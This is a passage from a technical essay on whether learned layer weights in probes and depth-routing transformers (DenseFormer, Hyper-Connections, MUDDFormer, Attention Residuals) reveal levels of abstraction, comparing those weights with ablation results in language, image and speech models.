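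Javadov has run the erasure test on a language model with depth routing, and removing the sources with the most weight didn't do the most damage. Nobody seems to have published a transplant test or whole-model adversaries for layer weights. A transplant test on probes would take little compute. One could train a probe with a scalar mix, freeze its layer weights in a simpler linear probe, and check whether they beat both equal weights and the weights the linear probe learns itself.

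The scale problem described earlier provides one kind of whole-model adversary that needs no training. If later layers read layer 5's output only through layer weights that can take any value, doubling that output and halving every weight on it changes a chart of the weights, but not the weighted norms or what the later layers compute.

All the tests that change a trained model share a weakness. A network that has never run without a certain source may fail when that source is removed just because the situation is unfamiliar. Bastings and Filippova make this point about erasing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds it into a definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and the model to have been trained to handle that kind of intervention. Randomly dropping sources during training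 could meet the training requirement for layer weights, but the result would apply to a model trained that way, which might use its layers differently from one that wasn't.

### Where layers differ from words

Layer weights have some advantages over attention weights as explanations. Each sum has far fewer weights, often ten to thirty instead of hundreds, which leaves less room for adversarial alternatives. A scalar mix also uses the same weights for all text, so an alternative has to work on every input at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to searching for alternative weights separately for each text would therefore not apply.

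How much a model's output constrains its layer weights also depends on the kind of output. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier depends on a single number, to which three layers would contribute 3, 1 and 2 if each had a weight of 1. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1, even though the two sets use entirely different layers. Now suppose the output also depends on a second number, to which the layers would contribute 0, 4 and 1. If the original weights were 0, 0 and 1, no other weights that sum to 1 would give the same totals for both numbers. A language model scores many thousands of possible next tokens, so its output should constrain the weights much more than a yes-or-no answer does.

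Overlap between layers removes part of this advantage, because moving weight between two nearly identical hidden states hardly changes any of the scores, however many there are. Attention was most informative in models without encoders, where each vector contained one word's information. This suggests that layer weights will be less informative, because each hidden state is a running total of the updates from many layers. Depth routing over separate updates avoids the direct overlap, although each update still depends on what earlier layers computed.

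The most important difference between attention weights and layer weights is that attention weights highlight words, which people can read. If a heatmap highlights "waste" in a film review, a reader has a hypothesis about the prediction and can test it by deleting the word. A reader who sees layer 18 highlighted in a chart first needs to know what that layer contributes, and the evidence on linguistic levels gives at best a rough answer. Layer weights would therefore explain less than attention weights even if both were perfectly faithful.

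Bastings and Filippova's alternative also identifies layers rather than levels of abstraction. To apply it, one can multiply each layer's update by the gradient of the output with respect to that update, which estimates the layer's effect through all later layers and not just at one weighted sum. This is a better starting point than the weights for finding out which layers mattered for a prediction, but it is still an approximation.

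### Whether attention over depth makes models easier to interpret

Kimi K3's use of Attention Residuals led to an online discussion of this question in 2026. One commenter expected the technique to make models more interpretable, because attention patterns are among the few large sets of numbers in a network that people can make sense of directly, and depth routing would provide similar patterns for layers. A related argument was that attention makes it easier to tell where something came from because it keeps items separate, while some architectures compress everything they have read into one vector. An ordinary transformer does this compression over depth, by adding every update to one running total.

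Another commenter saw the loss of that running total as a serious drawback. In an ordinary transformer, anything a later layer gets from earlier layers at the same token has to pass through the current hidden state, so researchers know where to look. With depth routing, a later layer can read an early output directly, so researchers have to examine all the stored sources together. Another objection was that how much layer 52 draws on layer 18 is harder to interpret than attention between words, because people know what the words mean.

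The case that depth routing makes models easier to interpret is weaker than it first appears. Researchers can already record each layer's update separately in an ordinary transformer, and they know that its weight in the running total is 1. Depth routing adds weights that vary by source and token, which give new information about how the model combines its layers. These weights could save circuit researchers a lot of work in choosing which connections to test first. Versions that group layers into blocks are also easier to examine, since they may have only ten sources. But the objection about meaning applies with or without this grouping, and it is the one that matters for claims about levels of abstraction.

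### When several weightings work equally well

Wiegreffe and Pinter's best-known reply to the adversarial results is that attention provides an explanation, not the only possible one, so the existence of another doesn't make the first false. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this. They accept that a model might provide a sufficient explanation instead of a complete one, but they think the model should ideally show all the plausible explanations.

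The reply is stronger for weights inside a model than for those of a probe. A model with depth routing computes its output with one particular set of weights, and training a different model to make the same predictions with other weights doesn't change how the original works. A frozen BERT has no layer weights of its own. If ten different mixes let a probe label semantic roles equally well, nothing about BERT favors the one that training happened to find, so anyone drawing conclusions about BERT should report the whole range of good mixes.

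How much the alternative weightings matter also depends on which layers they favor. If all the good weightings of a 32-layer model concentrate on layers 10 to 14, and probes find the same kinds of information in those layers, then a claim about the level of abstraction doesn't depend on which weighting is right. The claim fails if putting the weight on layers 1 to 3 instead works just as well, because the alternatives then suggest different levels. Claims about single layers are therefore much more fragile than claims about broad regions.

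It also matters whether an alternative set of layer weights belongs to the same model. Suppose a model that screens job applications puts most of its layer weight on early layers, which suggests that it relies on certain words. If a separately trained model puts its weight on middle layers and makes the same decisions, this only shows that the task doesn't require relying on early layers. But if moving the weight to middle layers in the original model, with nothing else changed, leaves its decisions the same, then those decisions didn't depend on the emphasis on early layers, even though the model used it.

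An auditor would still want to know whether the model responds to words or to meaning. Ordinary applications may not settle this, because the right words and the right meaning usually occur together. The auditor needs applications that have one without the other, such as one that describes the required experience without the usual terms, and one that lists the terms without the experience. Weightings that were equally good on ordinary applications may give different decisions on these. Even if they don't, the model's decisions on these applications are direct evidence of what it responds to, and the auditor can get them without looking at the layer weights.

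## Weights over depth inside language models

Unlike a probe's layer weights, which belong to the probe, depth-routing weights satisfy the first premise because the model itself computes with them. The remaining question is whether they also indicate a level of abstraction.

Researchers built these designs to improve predictions, not to explain them. The Kimi Team points out that every layer in an ordinary transformer receives the same kind of running total of earlier results, even though attention and MLPs might benefit from different mixtures. They also point out that a later layer can't selectively recover what the total has lost. The designs differ in what a later layer can read and in how the network sets the weights. Below, "layer" means an attention part together with its MLP, and "sublayer" means either one alone.

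### Fixed weights in DenseFormer

*DenseFormer* keeps the ordinary layers and adds a weighted sum after each one. If $x_0$ is the embedding and $x_i$ the output of layer $i$, the network computes

$$y_i = a_{i,0}\,x_0 + a_{i,1}\,x_1 + \dots + a_{i,i}\,x_i$$

and passes $y_i$ to layer $i+1$. The weights are plain learned numbers without a softmax, so they can be negative and needn't sum to 1. A 48-layer model has 1,224 of them, the same for every token.

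Training starts with a weight of 1 on the newest output and 0 on everything else, so the network begins as an ordinary transformer. This means DenseFormer's sources must be full outputs, not updates, which settles the disagreement described earlier. If $x_i$ were only an update, the starting weights would discard the embedding and all earlier updates.

A negative weight can remove part of an earlier output and leave the rest. Suppose a late layer's sum has a weight of 1 on the newest output and $-0.3$ on the embedding, and all earlier sums still have their starting weights. The newest output already contains the embedding once, so the embedding's total weight is 0.7.

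A 48-layer DenseFormer reached a perplexity of 17.84 on web text. An ordinary transformer reached 18.61 with 48 layers and needed 72 to reach 17.82. Adding only a learned scale to each ordinary skip connection gave 18.45, so most of the gain seems to come from direct access to the outputs of earlier layers.

### Several running totals in Hyper-Connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replace the single running total with several, usually four, which all start as copies of the embedding. At each sublayer, the network

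1. takes a weighted sum of the running totals as the sublayer's input,
2. mixes the running totals with one another, and
3. adds the sublayer's output to each of them, with a separate weight for each.

At the end, the network sums the running totals and predicts the next token from the result. All the weights are fixed after training in the static version, while in the dynamic version the network adds a small correction to them, computed from the current totals, so they vary by token.

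No single number in this design connects sublayer 5 to sublayer 12. One has to multiply the weights along the way. If sublayer $i$ writes with weights $\beta_i$, the matrices $A$ mix the totals, and sublayer $l$ reads with weights $\alpha_l$, then the weight of $i$'s output in $l$'s input is

$$w_{i \to l} = \beta_i^\top A_{i+1} \cdots A_{l-1}\, \alpha_l.$$

For example, suppose there are two running totals, and sublayer 1 writes only to the first while sublayer 3 reads only from the second. If we look only at their own weights, the two sublayers seem unconnected. But if the mixing step at sublayer 2 copies half of the first total into the second, sublayer 1's output reaches sublayer 3 with a weight of 0.5.

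In a model with about a billion parameters, dynamic weights over a single total gave a slightly worse validation loss than an ordinary transformer (2.819 against 2.811), but dynamic weights over four totals lowered it to 2.781.

### Weights computed for each token

MUDDFormer takes a weighted sum of full layer outputs, as DenseFormer does, but it computes new weights for every token. After each layer, a small two-layer network takes the current hidden state and produces one number for each available output. The model adds these numbers to fixed learned weights. As Xiao and colleagues note, the network uses only the current state and doesn't compare it with the earlier outputs. If layer 3 gets an unusually large weight at some token, this reflects the current hidden state at that token and only indirectly what layer 3 produced there.

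MUDDFormer also gives each layer four separate mixes of earlier outputs. Three are used for attention, which computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Matching a token's query against the keys of the available tokens determines how much of each one's value it receives. An ordinary layer computes queries, keys and values from the same hidden state, while MUDDFormer uses a different mix for each. The fourth mix is for the residual path, the running total to which the layer adds its update.

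Xiao and colleagues trained models with 405 million parameters, each with one of the four inputs returned to an ordinary connection. Perplexity rose from 10.77 to 10.89 for queries, 10.90 for keys, 11.05 for values and 11.14 for the residual path. The increase was largest for the residual path, so their statement that values benefit most from the extra connections is true only among the three attention inputs.

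DeepCrossAttention, a similar design from Google, combines earlier layers' outputs using learned weights that depend on the input (Heddes, Javanmard and colleagues, *Deep Cross Attention*). PyPI's *Deep Cross Attention*, an independent implementation, highlights the idea that queries, keys and values can come from different earlier layers. According to Google Research's November 2026 blog post *Supercharging transformer residual connections*, models with this design reach the same quality up to three times faster.

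### A softmax over depth in Attention Residuals

In Attention Residuals, a sublayer reads the separate updates of earlier sublayers instead of full outputs. Write $v_0$ for the embedding and $v_i$ for the update from sublayer $i$. Each sublayer $l$ has one learned query vector $q_l$, and its weight on source $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp(q_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_j))}.$$

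Its input is the weighted sum of the sources. The norm function divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a source's score depends on its direction and not its length.

In the two-number network used earlier, suppose the fourth layer has the query $(0, 1)$, which favors sources with a large second number:

| Source | Vector | Score | Weight | Length after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
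| Embedding | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Layer 1 | $(1, 2)$ | 1.26 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Layer 2 | $(0, 1)$ | 1.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Layer 3 | $(-2, 1)$ | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The weighted sum is about $(0.07, 1.24)$. Layer 2 has the largest weight because its direction matches the query best. But the weights apply to the original vectors, so layer 1's contribution is almost twice as long as layer 2's. Layer 3's contribution is also slightly longer than layer 2's, although layer 3 has less than half the weight.

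The Kimi Team trained variants of a 16-layer model to test parts of the design:

| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.766 |
| DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| Attention Residuals with fixed weights | 1.749 |
| Attention Residuals without normalization in the scores | 1.743 |
| Attention Residuals | 1.737 |
| Attention Residuals with a query computed from the current hidden state | 1.731 |

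The Kimi Team takes DenseFormer's lack of any gain here as a sign that weights need to depend on the input. That can't be the whole reason, because Attention Residuals with fixed weights, the same for all text, still got more than half of the full method's improvement. This result is mildly encouraging for charts that average the weights over many tokens, but the fixed weights came from a separately trained model, so it doesn't show how much the weights vary in the full version.

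### Blocks and the models that use them

The full method has to keep every sublayer's update available. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with this kind of depth routing, estimates that a simple implementation would triple the memory for saved activations during training. Large models therefore use Block Attention Residuals. The network divides the sublayers into blocks and sums the updates within each one:

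$$b_n = \sum_{j \in \text{block } n} u_j, \qquad b_0 = \text{the embedding}.$$

A sublayer in block $n$ then applies the softmax to $b_0, b_1, \dots, b_{n-1}$ and, unless it is the first sublayer in the block, the partial sum of the current block. The Kimi Team notes that a single block covering the whole network would restore the ordinary running total, with the embedding kept as a separate source, and that blocks of one sublayer would restore the full method.

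Grouping layers changes the weights even if nothing else changes. Suppose layers 1 and 2 in the example form a block, with the sum $(1, 3)$. With the same query, the weights are 0.15 on the embedding, 0.57 on the block and 0.28 on layer 3. The updates from layers 1 and 2 each get a weight of 0.57, up from 0.34 and 0.39, partly because the total weight is divided among fewer sources. The Kimi Team observed "sharper, more decisive" weights in the block version of its model, and some of that sharpness may come from having fewer sources.

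The best-known model with Block Attention Residuals is the Kimi Team's own Kimi K3. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the technique gives small but consistent improvements and adds about 4% overhead in training and 2% in running the model. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base uses blocks of eight sublayers, four attention and four MLP. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ten architectures, also mentions DeepSeek V4, which uses a relative of Hyper-Connections. Depth-routing weights are no longer confined to small experiments, although most published charts of them come from small models.

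### Patterns in the learned weights

Three of these designs come with published charts of their weights, which show some similar patterns:

| Design | Nearby layers | Embedding | Attention and MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFormer | Large weights on the newest output and the ones just before it | Large weights, positive in early layers and negative in late ones | Not separated |
| Hyper-Connections | Most weight on a few nearby sublayers, though some of the lowest ones feed most of the network | Reaches most sublayers but not the final output | In the lower part of the network, attention outputs rarely travel far |
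| Attention Residuals | Largest weight usually on the immediate predecessor | Some weight throughout, especially before attention | Attention reads from a wider range of depths than MLPs do |

DenseFormer's charts look very similar for 48 and 72 layers and stay consistent across three random seeds, so the patterns are not just noise. This is better evidence of stability than exists for most layer weights, at least for the broad pattern.

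The strong weight on nearby layers means different things in different designs. DenseFormer and Hyper-Connections start training as ordinary transformers, so some of their weight on nearby layers may be left over from the starting point. Attention Residuals starts with equal weights, so its preference for the immediate predecessor must come from training. The outputs being weighted also differ, because the newest output in DenseFormer contains most of what came before it, while the immediate predecessor in the full version of Attention Residuals is a single update.

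The Kimi Team suggests that attention layers read from a wide range of layers because they route information across the network, while MLPs work more locally. In Hyper-Connections, the attention outputs in the lower network mostly feed the MLP right after them. Zhu and colleagues also found that MLP outputs are much larger than attention outputs, so equal weights on the two would not mean equal contributions. These results are consistent with attention gathering information from many depths and the next MLP turning it into a form the rest of the network can use, but the charts alone don't establish this.

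The embedding is the source most clearly linked to one level of abstraction, because it depends only on the token. A large weight on it shows that a layer has access to the word's identity, but not that the layer handles only word forms, since the same sum usually includes other sources. For example, a layer resolving what "it" refers to could combine the identity of "vase" with contextual information from other layers.

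The late negative weights in DenseFormer are also large, so a chart of absolute values would suggest that the network relies strongly on word identity in the same layers where it is removing it. DenseFormer interprets this as the model ceasing to represent the current token and starting to build the next one. It reports that hidden states stay similar to the token's embedding through the early layers and become much less similar near the end. Attention Residuals can't subtract a source this way because softmax weights are always positive. Some sublayer would have to write an update that cancels the embedding.

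### Small weights that matter

Most of DenseFormer's weights are small, but they affect the model's performance, so interpreting only the bright cells in the chart leaves out weights that matter. When the researchers set the smallest weights in a trained 48-layer model to zero, perplexity rose sharply once they had dropped more than about 15%.

One possible reason is the scale problem, since a small weight may apply to a long vector. The effects of many small weights may also add up. Removing weights throughout the network also changes the input to many layers at once, so errors can build up.

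The result shows that this trained model depended on its small weights, but not that a DenseFormer needs so many connections. A model trained from the start with only 5% of the connections reached a perplexity of 17.87, almost as good as the full version's 17.84. Its layers had learned to work without the missing connections, whereas the pruned model's connections were removed only after training.

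Which connections a model keeps also matters, and the size of the weights was a poor guide to which ones to keep. Since the largest weights are often on nearby layers and the embedding, the researchers trained a model that could read only the last four outputs and the embedding. It kept 16% of the connections and reached 18.28. Another model kept 8%, spaced evenly at every twelfth layer, and reached 17.96. The Kimi Team got a similar result when it limited each sublayer to the embedding and the eight most recent updates. These sources include the ones that usually get the most weight, but the loss was 1.764, hardly better than the ordinary transformer's 1.766. Apparently some of the benefit comes from distant sources with modest weights.

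### Why the weights still don't name a level

Depth routing should plausibly make layers easier to label. Wang and colleagues swapped pairs of layers in the last three quarters of their 32-layer models. About 46% of swaps changed the loss by more than 15% in Attention Residuals, compared with about 8% in an ordinary transformer. The later layers of Attention Residuals are therefore much less interchangeable, as one would expect if each had a more specific function.

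A specific job need not be linguistic, though. Wang and colleagues also read a next-token prediction from each depth and compared it with the final prediction. The predictions steadily approached the final one in the ordinary transformer, but did so much less steadily in Attention Residuals. This makes it riskier to transfer labels such as "middle layers handle syntax" from ordinary transformers, where each hidden state builds directly on the last.

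A source can also get a high weight in Attention Residuals for reasons that have little to do with what it contains. In Yu and colleagues' equations, the same vector determines a source's weight and supplies its content. A sublayer can therefore get a high weight from a later one by adding a component that points along the later query. That component might serve mainly to match the query, while the useful information lies in other directions. A high weight shows that the source matched the query, but not what the later sublayer took from it.

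Some sources may serve as defaults. The Kimi Team reports that certain layers get high weight whatever the input, and compares them to attention sinks, the tokens that attention heads tend to weight heavily when no other token is relevant. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so some sources get weight even when a sublayer uses little from earlier ones. The comparison doesn't establish that the favored layers work this way, but it is a possibility to rule out before interpreting their high weights as a preference for some kind of information.

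A single weight also scales everything in a source. An update may carry syntactic information in some directions and semantic information in others, and the weight can't scale one without the other. The Kimi Team tried giving 16 groups of coordinates their own weights in the block version, and the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752. They conclude that when a layer's output is relevant, it is relevant as a whole. If so, finer weights might not separate the kinds of information that linguists distinguish either.

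Blocks make this problem worse because all the updates in a block share one weight. It is mildest for the partial sum near the start of a block, which may contain only one update, so interpreting a sublayer's weights requires knowing its position in its block.

A layer with separate mixes for queries, keys and values can read from a different depth for each. For example, a layer choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" might build its query from a late layer that represents the need for a subject, its keys from a middle layer that identifies "keys" as the subject, and its values from an early layer that still contains the plural ending. Someone could then conclude that the layer works with word form or with syntax, depending on whether they looked only at the values or only at the keys. An average over all three mixes would not describe any of the three steps.

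### A pattern produced by the design

Wang and colleagues found a pattern in Block Attention Residuals that seems to come from the architecture. They trained models of different depths, making the deeper ones narrower so that each had about 400 million parameters. Following the settings for Kimi K3, they used eight blocks at every depth, so deeper models had more layers per block.

In the first few layers, nearly all the weight went to the embedding and almost none to the current block's partial sum, so each layer's input contained little of what the layers just before it had computed for the same token. According to Wang and colleagues, the weight on the partial sum rises only once the network has saved its first block. This pattern held in the first 2 layers of the 16-layer model, the first 5 of the 24-layer model and the first 8 of the 32-layer model.

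A chart for the 32-layer model would seem to show that the first quarter of the network concentrates on word forms. But that stretch takes up only an eighth of the 16-layer model, which was trained on the same kind of text with the same recipe. English depends on word forms to the same degree in both cases, but the networks differ in shape, including block size.

These early layers are still useful because their updates go into the block's sum, which later layers can read. But they work more or less in parallel on the same input instead of building on one another. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Block Attention Residuals did best with 20 layers (a loss of 2.715) and got worse by 32 (2.730), while the full version kept improving with depth.

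The block schedule probably doesn't fully explain why the weight stays on the embedding. Given the block sizes Wang and colleagues report, the first block should be complete after 3 layers in the 24-layer model and 4 in the 32-layer model, but the weight stays on the embedding for 5 and 8 layers, respectively. Unless the implementation differs from the description, something else must keep it there after the first block is complete. The main evidence that the block design matters is that the weight stays on the embedding for more layers as the blocks get larger, though the models' depth and width also change.

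### Direct and composed weights

A depth-routing weight describes only the direct step from one layer to another, but information can also travel through the layers between them. In Attention Residuals, suppose layer 6 puts almost no weight on layer 2's update but a high weight on layer 5's. If layer 5 computed its update from layer 2's, layer 6 may still depend heavily on layer 2. A low direct weight is therefore weak evidence that one layer doesn't depend on another.

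The mixing steps in Hyper-Connections are weighted sums, so multiplying them together gives the exact total weight with which an output reaches a later sublayer without passing through any others in between. Zhu and colleagues had to calculate these totals before they could chart the weights, and Wang and colleagues used the same method to compare designs. In Hyper-Connections, the total weights were largest between nearby sublayers but remained substantial over longer distances. The same method works for DenseFormer and MUDDFormer.

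Several mixing steps combined can look very different from any single step. DeepSeek V4's variant of Hyper-Connections is related to mHC, a design that constrains the mixing matrices so that each row and column sums to approximately 1. Suppose there are two running totals, and each mixing step keeps 80% of each total and takes 20% from the other. Each step looks selective, but after five steps the split is about 54% to 46%, and after ten it is 50.3% to 49.7%, so it hardly matters which total an early layer wrote to. Wang and colleagues found something similar in real mHC models, where the products of the mixing matrices came closer to a plain average than in unconstrained Hyper-Connections. Someone who examined only single steps would overestimate how well the network keeps early contributions apart.

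Even composed weights leave out every route that passes through a later attention or MLP sublayer. These sublayers aren't linear, so no fixed number describes how much of layer 2's output remains in layer 5's update. The amount depends on the text, and researchers have to estimate it with gradients or test it by intervention, as Javadov did for Block Attention Residuals.

Hyper-Connections shows why such tests are necessary. Wang and colleagues removed single layers and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Removing the first layer lowered accuracy by far the most. Most of the later layers could be removed individually with little effect, even though many of their outputs reached distant sublayers with substantial composed weights.

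## Tests of layer weights against ablation and layer performance

Researchers have to compare the weights with a separate measurement to test the fourth premise, that behavior depends on the weighted route. Javadov removed sources from a small language model. Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, removed layers from the output heads of image classifiers. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, compared the layer weights of speech model probes with each layer's performance on its own. The weights had some relation to the measurement in all three studies, but how closely they matched depended heavily on what the researchers measured.

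### Removing sources from a language model

Javadov studied a model with Block Attention Residuals, in which each sublayer assigns softmax weights to the embedding and to blocks of earlier updates. The model has 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and eight blocks. Each of 200 prompts lists two to four names with a value for each, such as a color or a shape, and then repeats one of the names. The model's answer is whichever of four possible values it gives the highest probability. It is right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

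Javadov sorts the sources into four groups: the embedding, the current source (the partial sum of the block in progress), the previous block, and all older blocks. The test is the ablation described earlier, called mask-and-renormalize. If $m_s$ is 0 for the sources to remove and 1 for the rest, the new weights are

$$\tilde{\alpha}_s = \frac{m_s\,\alpha_s}{m_1\alpha_1 + m_2\alpha_2 + \dots + m_S\alpha_S}.$$

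The ablation can cover the whole network, only attention or MLP sublayers, or only the early, middle or late third of the layers.

For comparison, Javadov ran the same test on a control model whose weights carry no learned information. This is an ordinary transformer of the same size, loaded into the code for depth routing. Its queries are all zero, so the content of the sources has no influence, and the current source gets a fixed bonus of 3 on its score. With $S$ sources, the current source's weight is therefore

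$$\frac{e^3}{S - 1 + e^3},$$

which is 0.95 with two sources and 0.74 with eight. The average over the network is 0.840, exactly what Javadov measured. A chart of these weights would seem to show a model that has learned to rely on its current state, but the weights come entirely from the formula.

Even so, the formula's weights pass a crude version of the test. Removing the current source lowered the control's accuracy from 56% to 30.5%, while removing any other group had almost no effect. An ordinary transformer needs its current hidden state, and the formula gives that state most of the weight. Agreement between weights and ablation therefore doesn't show that training produced the weights. In finer detail, though, the formula's weights don't match the ablation results. They are identical for attention and MLP sublayers, but removing the current source lowered the log-probability of the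 correct answer by 2.64 in attention sublayers and by 8.82 in MLPs.

The results below are for the model trained with depth routing. "Cost" is the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. Assuming natural logarithms, a fall of 1.25 divides the answer's probability by about 3.5, and a fall of 6.38 divides it by about 590.

| Source | Weight in attention | Cost in attention | Weight in MLPs | Cost in MLPs |
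|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current source | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

Javadov concludes that weight and causal importance "dissociate sharply". In the MLPs, the current source has more than twice the embedding's weight, but removing the embedding hurts performance five times as much as removing the current source. In attention, the older blocks have the largest weight, but removing them hurts performance less than removing the current source.

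This is a fair description of the sizes, but less so of the ranks. In both kinds of sublayer, the weights and the ablation effects rank the four groups in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.8, but with only four groups, agreement at least this close would happen by chance one time in six. The weights could therefore help a researcher decide which sources to test first, but they would be a poor estimate of how much each source matters.

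### How much of the mismatch comes from the measurements

Some of the mismatch may be due to averaging over depth. Removing the embedding does nearly all of its damage in the MLPs of the first nine layers and almost none in later layers, but the embedding's weight of 0.228 is an average over the whole network. If the embedding had a weight of 0.6 in the first nine layers and 0.05 in the other 19, the average would also be about 0.23, and the layer-by-layer weights would be highest where removal does the most damage. This is quite plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the weight in the first layers of similar models went to the embedding. The result is therefore good evidence against averages over depth, but weaker evidence against layer-by-layer weights.

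The weights and the ablation effects also cover different tokens and prompts. Javadov averaged the weights at the final token, and only for prompts that the model answered correctly. The ablation applies to the whole prompt, and its effects are averaged over all 200 prompts. To answer correctly, the model has to process the names and values earlier in the prompt and then find the right pair. If removing the embedding mainly disrupts the processing of those earlier tokens, the weights at the final token may be a poor indicator of the damage.

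Early layers also have very few sources. The first four can read only the embedding and the current source, so removing either one leaves them with a single source. The next four can also read one completed block. Older blocks aren't available until layer 9, so removing them could hardly affect early layers. The effects of removing sources are therefore concentrated in early layers partly because of which sources exist there. This can't be the whole explanation, because early attention sublayers have as few sources as early MLPs, yet removing the embedding from those attention sublayers has an effect of only 0.14.

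This difference between attention and MLPs is the study's most convincing mismatch between layer weights and ablation results. The embedding's average weight is similar in attention (0.195) and the MLPs (0.228), but ablating it does about 50 times as much harm in the MLPs. Averaging over depth could explain this only if attention and MLPs spread their weight on the embedding very differently across layers.

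The previous block may have no detectable effect simply because its contribution is small. Javadov emphasizes the contrast between this lack of effect and the block's appreciable weight, but that weight is below 0.1. The older blocks in the MLPs also have weights below 0.1, and removing them slightly helped. In the control, groups with weights of 0.04 to 0.08 had almost no effect either.

It is also unclear how much the sources overlap. When Javadov removed every source except the current one from the control, accuracy fell only from 56% to 55.5%. An ordinary transformer couldn't work from a single block's updates, so the control's current source must be the full running total. If the same is true of the trained model, its current source already includes earlier layers' work, and its weights have the overlap problem described earlier for hidden states.

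The study covers one trained model and one artificial task. With 200 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 54% is about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence. The model comes from an open reimplementation of Attention Residuals, not from the Kimi Team, and the reimplementation adds a learned bonus for the current source. The results may not carry over to models such as Kimi K3.

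The task also doesn't test levels of abstraction, because looking up a value in a list doesn't require the model to separate syntax from meaning. It makes sense that early MLPs need the embedding when the task is to match and copy particular words, but this doesn't show that the model relies on word forms for other kinds of text.

### Layer weights in image classifiers

Vessio's results for LAYA, an output head for image classifiers, are more favorable to layer weights in a 2026 revision of the paper. LAYA converts the layers' outputs to vectors of equal size, and a small network uses these vectors to compute a softmax weight for each layer. The classifier then predicts from the weighted sum of the vectors. The weights depend on the image, so they can differ between a picture of a sandal and one of a T-shirt.

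For each image, Vessio removed one layer at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. The question was whether the layers with more weight were also the ones whose removal lowered confidence more. The comparison included two gradient methods. Gradient × activation is the layer version of the saliency method described earlier, and integrated gradients averages the gradient as a layer's vector grows from zero to its actual value. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the effects of removal:

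| Method | Clothing (3 layers) | Objects (3 layers) | Artworks (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| LAYA's weights | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Scalar-mix weights | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look because two of the networks have only three layers. With three layers and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A method that always finds the most important layer and guesses the order of the other two would average 0.75. On the object images (CIFAR-10), LAYA puts almost all of its weight on the last layer, so its 0.83 mostly reflects finding that layer. On the clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), the weights vary much more from image to image, so the 0.86 is better evidence.

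In the most demanding test, on artworks, Vessio used a frozen vision transformer with 12 layers. LAYA's correlation was only 0.36, hardly better than the scalar mix's. But LAYA's highest weight was a good indicator of the most important layer. Removing the layer with the highest weight lowered confidence by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.57 for gradient × activation and 0.34 for the scalar mix. LAYA concentrated its weight on four of the 12 layers, so the order of the other eight may have lowered the correlation without mattering much for the prediction.

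Vessio scored every method on the trained LAYA model, which has no fixed mixing weights. The scalar-mix weights therefore had to come from a separately trained model, and the test measures how well they describe LAYA rather than their own model. The result of 0.26 on clothing shows the risk of explaining one model with another's weights. Testing the scalar mix itself would require removing layers from the scalar-mix model.

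The test of LAYA's weights was also easier to pass than the one in Javadov's study. The ablation seems to have removed a layer only from the output head's input, because removing an early layer from the network itself would have disrupted every layer after it. This kind of ablation subtracts the layer's vector, multiplied by its weight, from the weighted sum, so removing a layer with a tiny weight changes the sum little. Close agreement between the weights and the ablation results is good evidence that the weights track each layer's contribution to this sum, but it is little evidence of how the network produced the vectors.

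The difference matters when deciding which layers to simplify or remove. Vessio suggests that layers with consistently negligible weight might be candidates, particularly with further training. In the network for object images, those would be the first two of three layers, even though the last layer gets all its input through them.

The weights also differ between classes in ways that could be read as differences in abstraction. The first layer got the most weight for sandals, and the middle layer got the most for T-shirts. Among the artworks, the model relied mostly on layer 7 for Cubism and layer 9 for Impressionism. Vessio acknowledges that the weights alone don't establish which visual properties a layer encodes, so they can't show whether the model recognizes Impressionism by brushwork and Cubism by geometry.

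### Speech models and single-layer performance

Yang and colleagues compared layer weights with the performance of individual layers in speech models, which turn a recording into a sequence of hidden states. Their benchmark, SUPERB, freezes each speech model and trains a small task model on a scalar mix of its layers. Researchers often interpret the mixing weights as showing which layers matter for a task. To check this, Yang and colleagues also trained the task model on one layer at a time and measured its performance. They tested only odd-numbered layers to save computation.

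They first had to deal with a severe case of the scale problem. In the large versions of three speech models, the last layer's vectors contain much smaller numbers than the other layers' vectors do, and its weight was extremely large. In one of these models, wav2vec 2.0, the last layer has little useful information when tested alone. The large weight was apparently making up for the small numbers. Yang and colleagues therefore normalized every layer before mixing, which didn't change performance on the tasks. The rank correlations between the new weights and each layer's own performance were:

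| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.71 |
| Speaker identification | 0.49 |
| Phoneme recognition (identifying speech sounds) | 0.39 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | −0.69 |

Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the weights are unreliable for interpreting a model, but their statement that the weights "are not informative" is too strong. Four of the five correlations are positive and statistically significant, so the weights contain some information about which layers perform well. But they are a poor way to find the best layer. For speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best-performing one in either model that Yang and colleagues charted.

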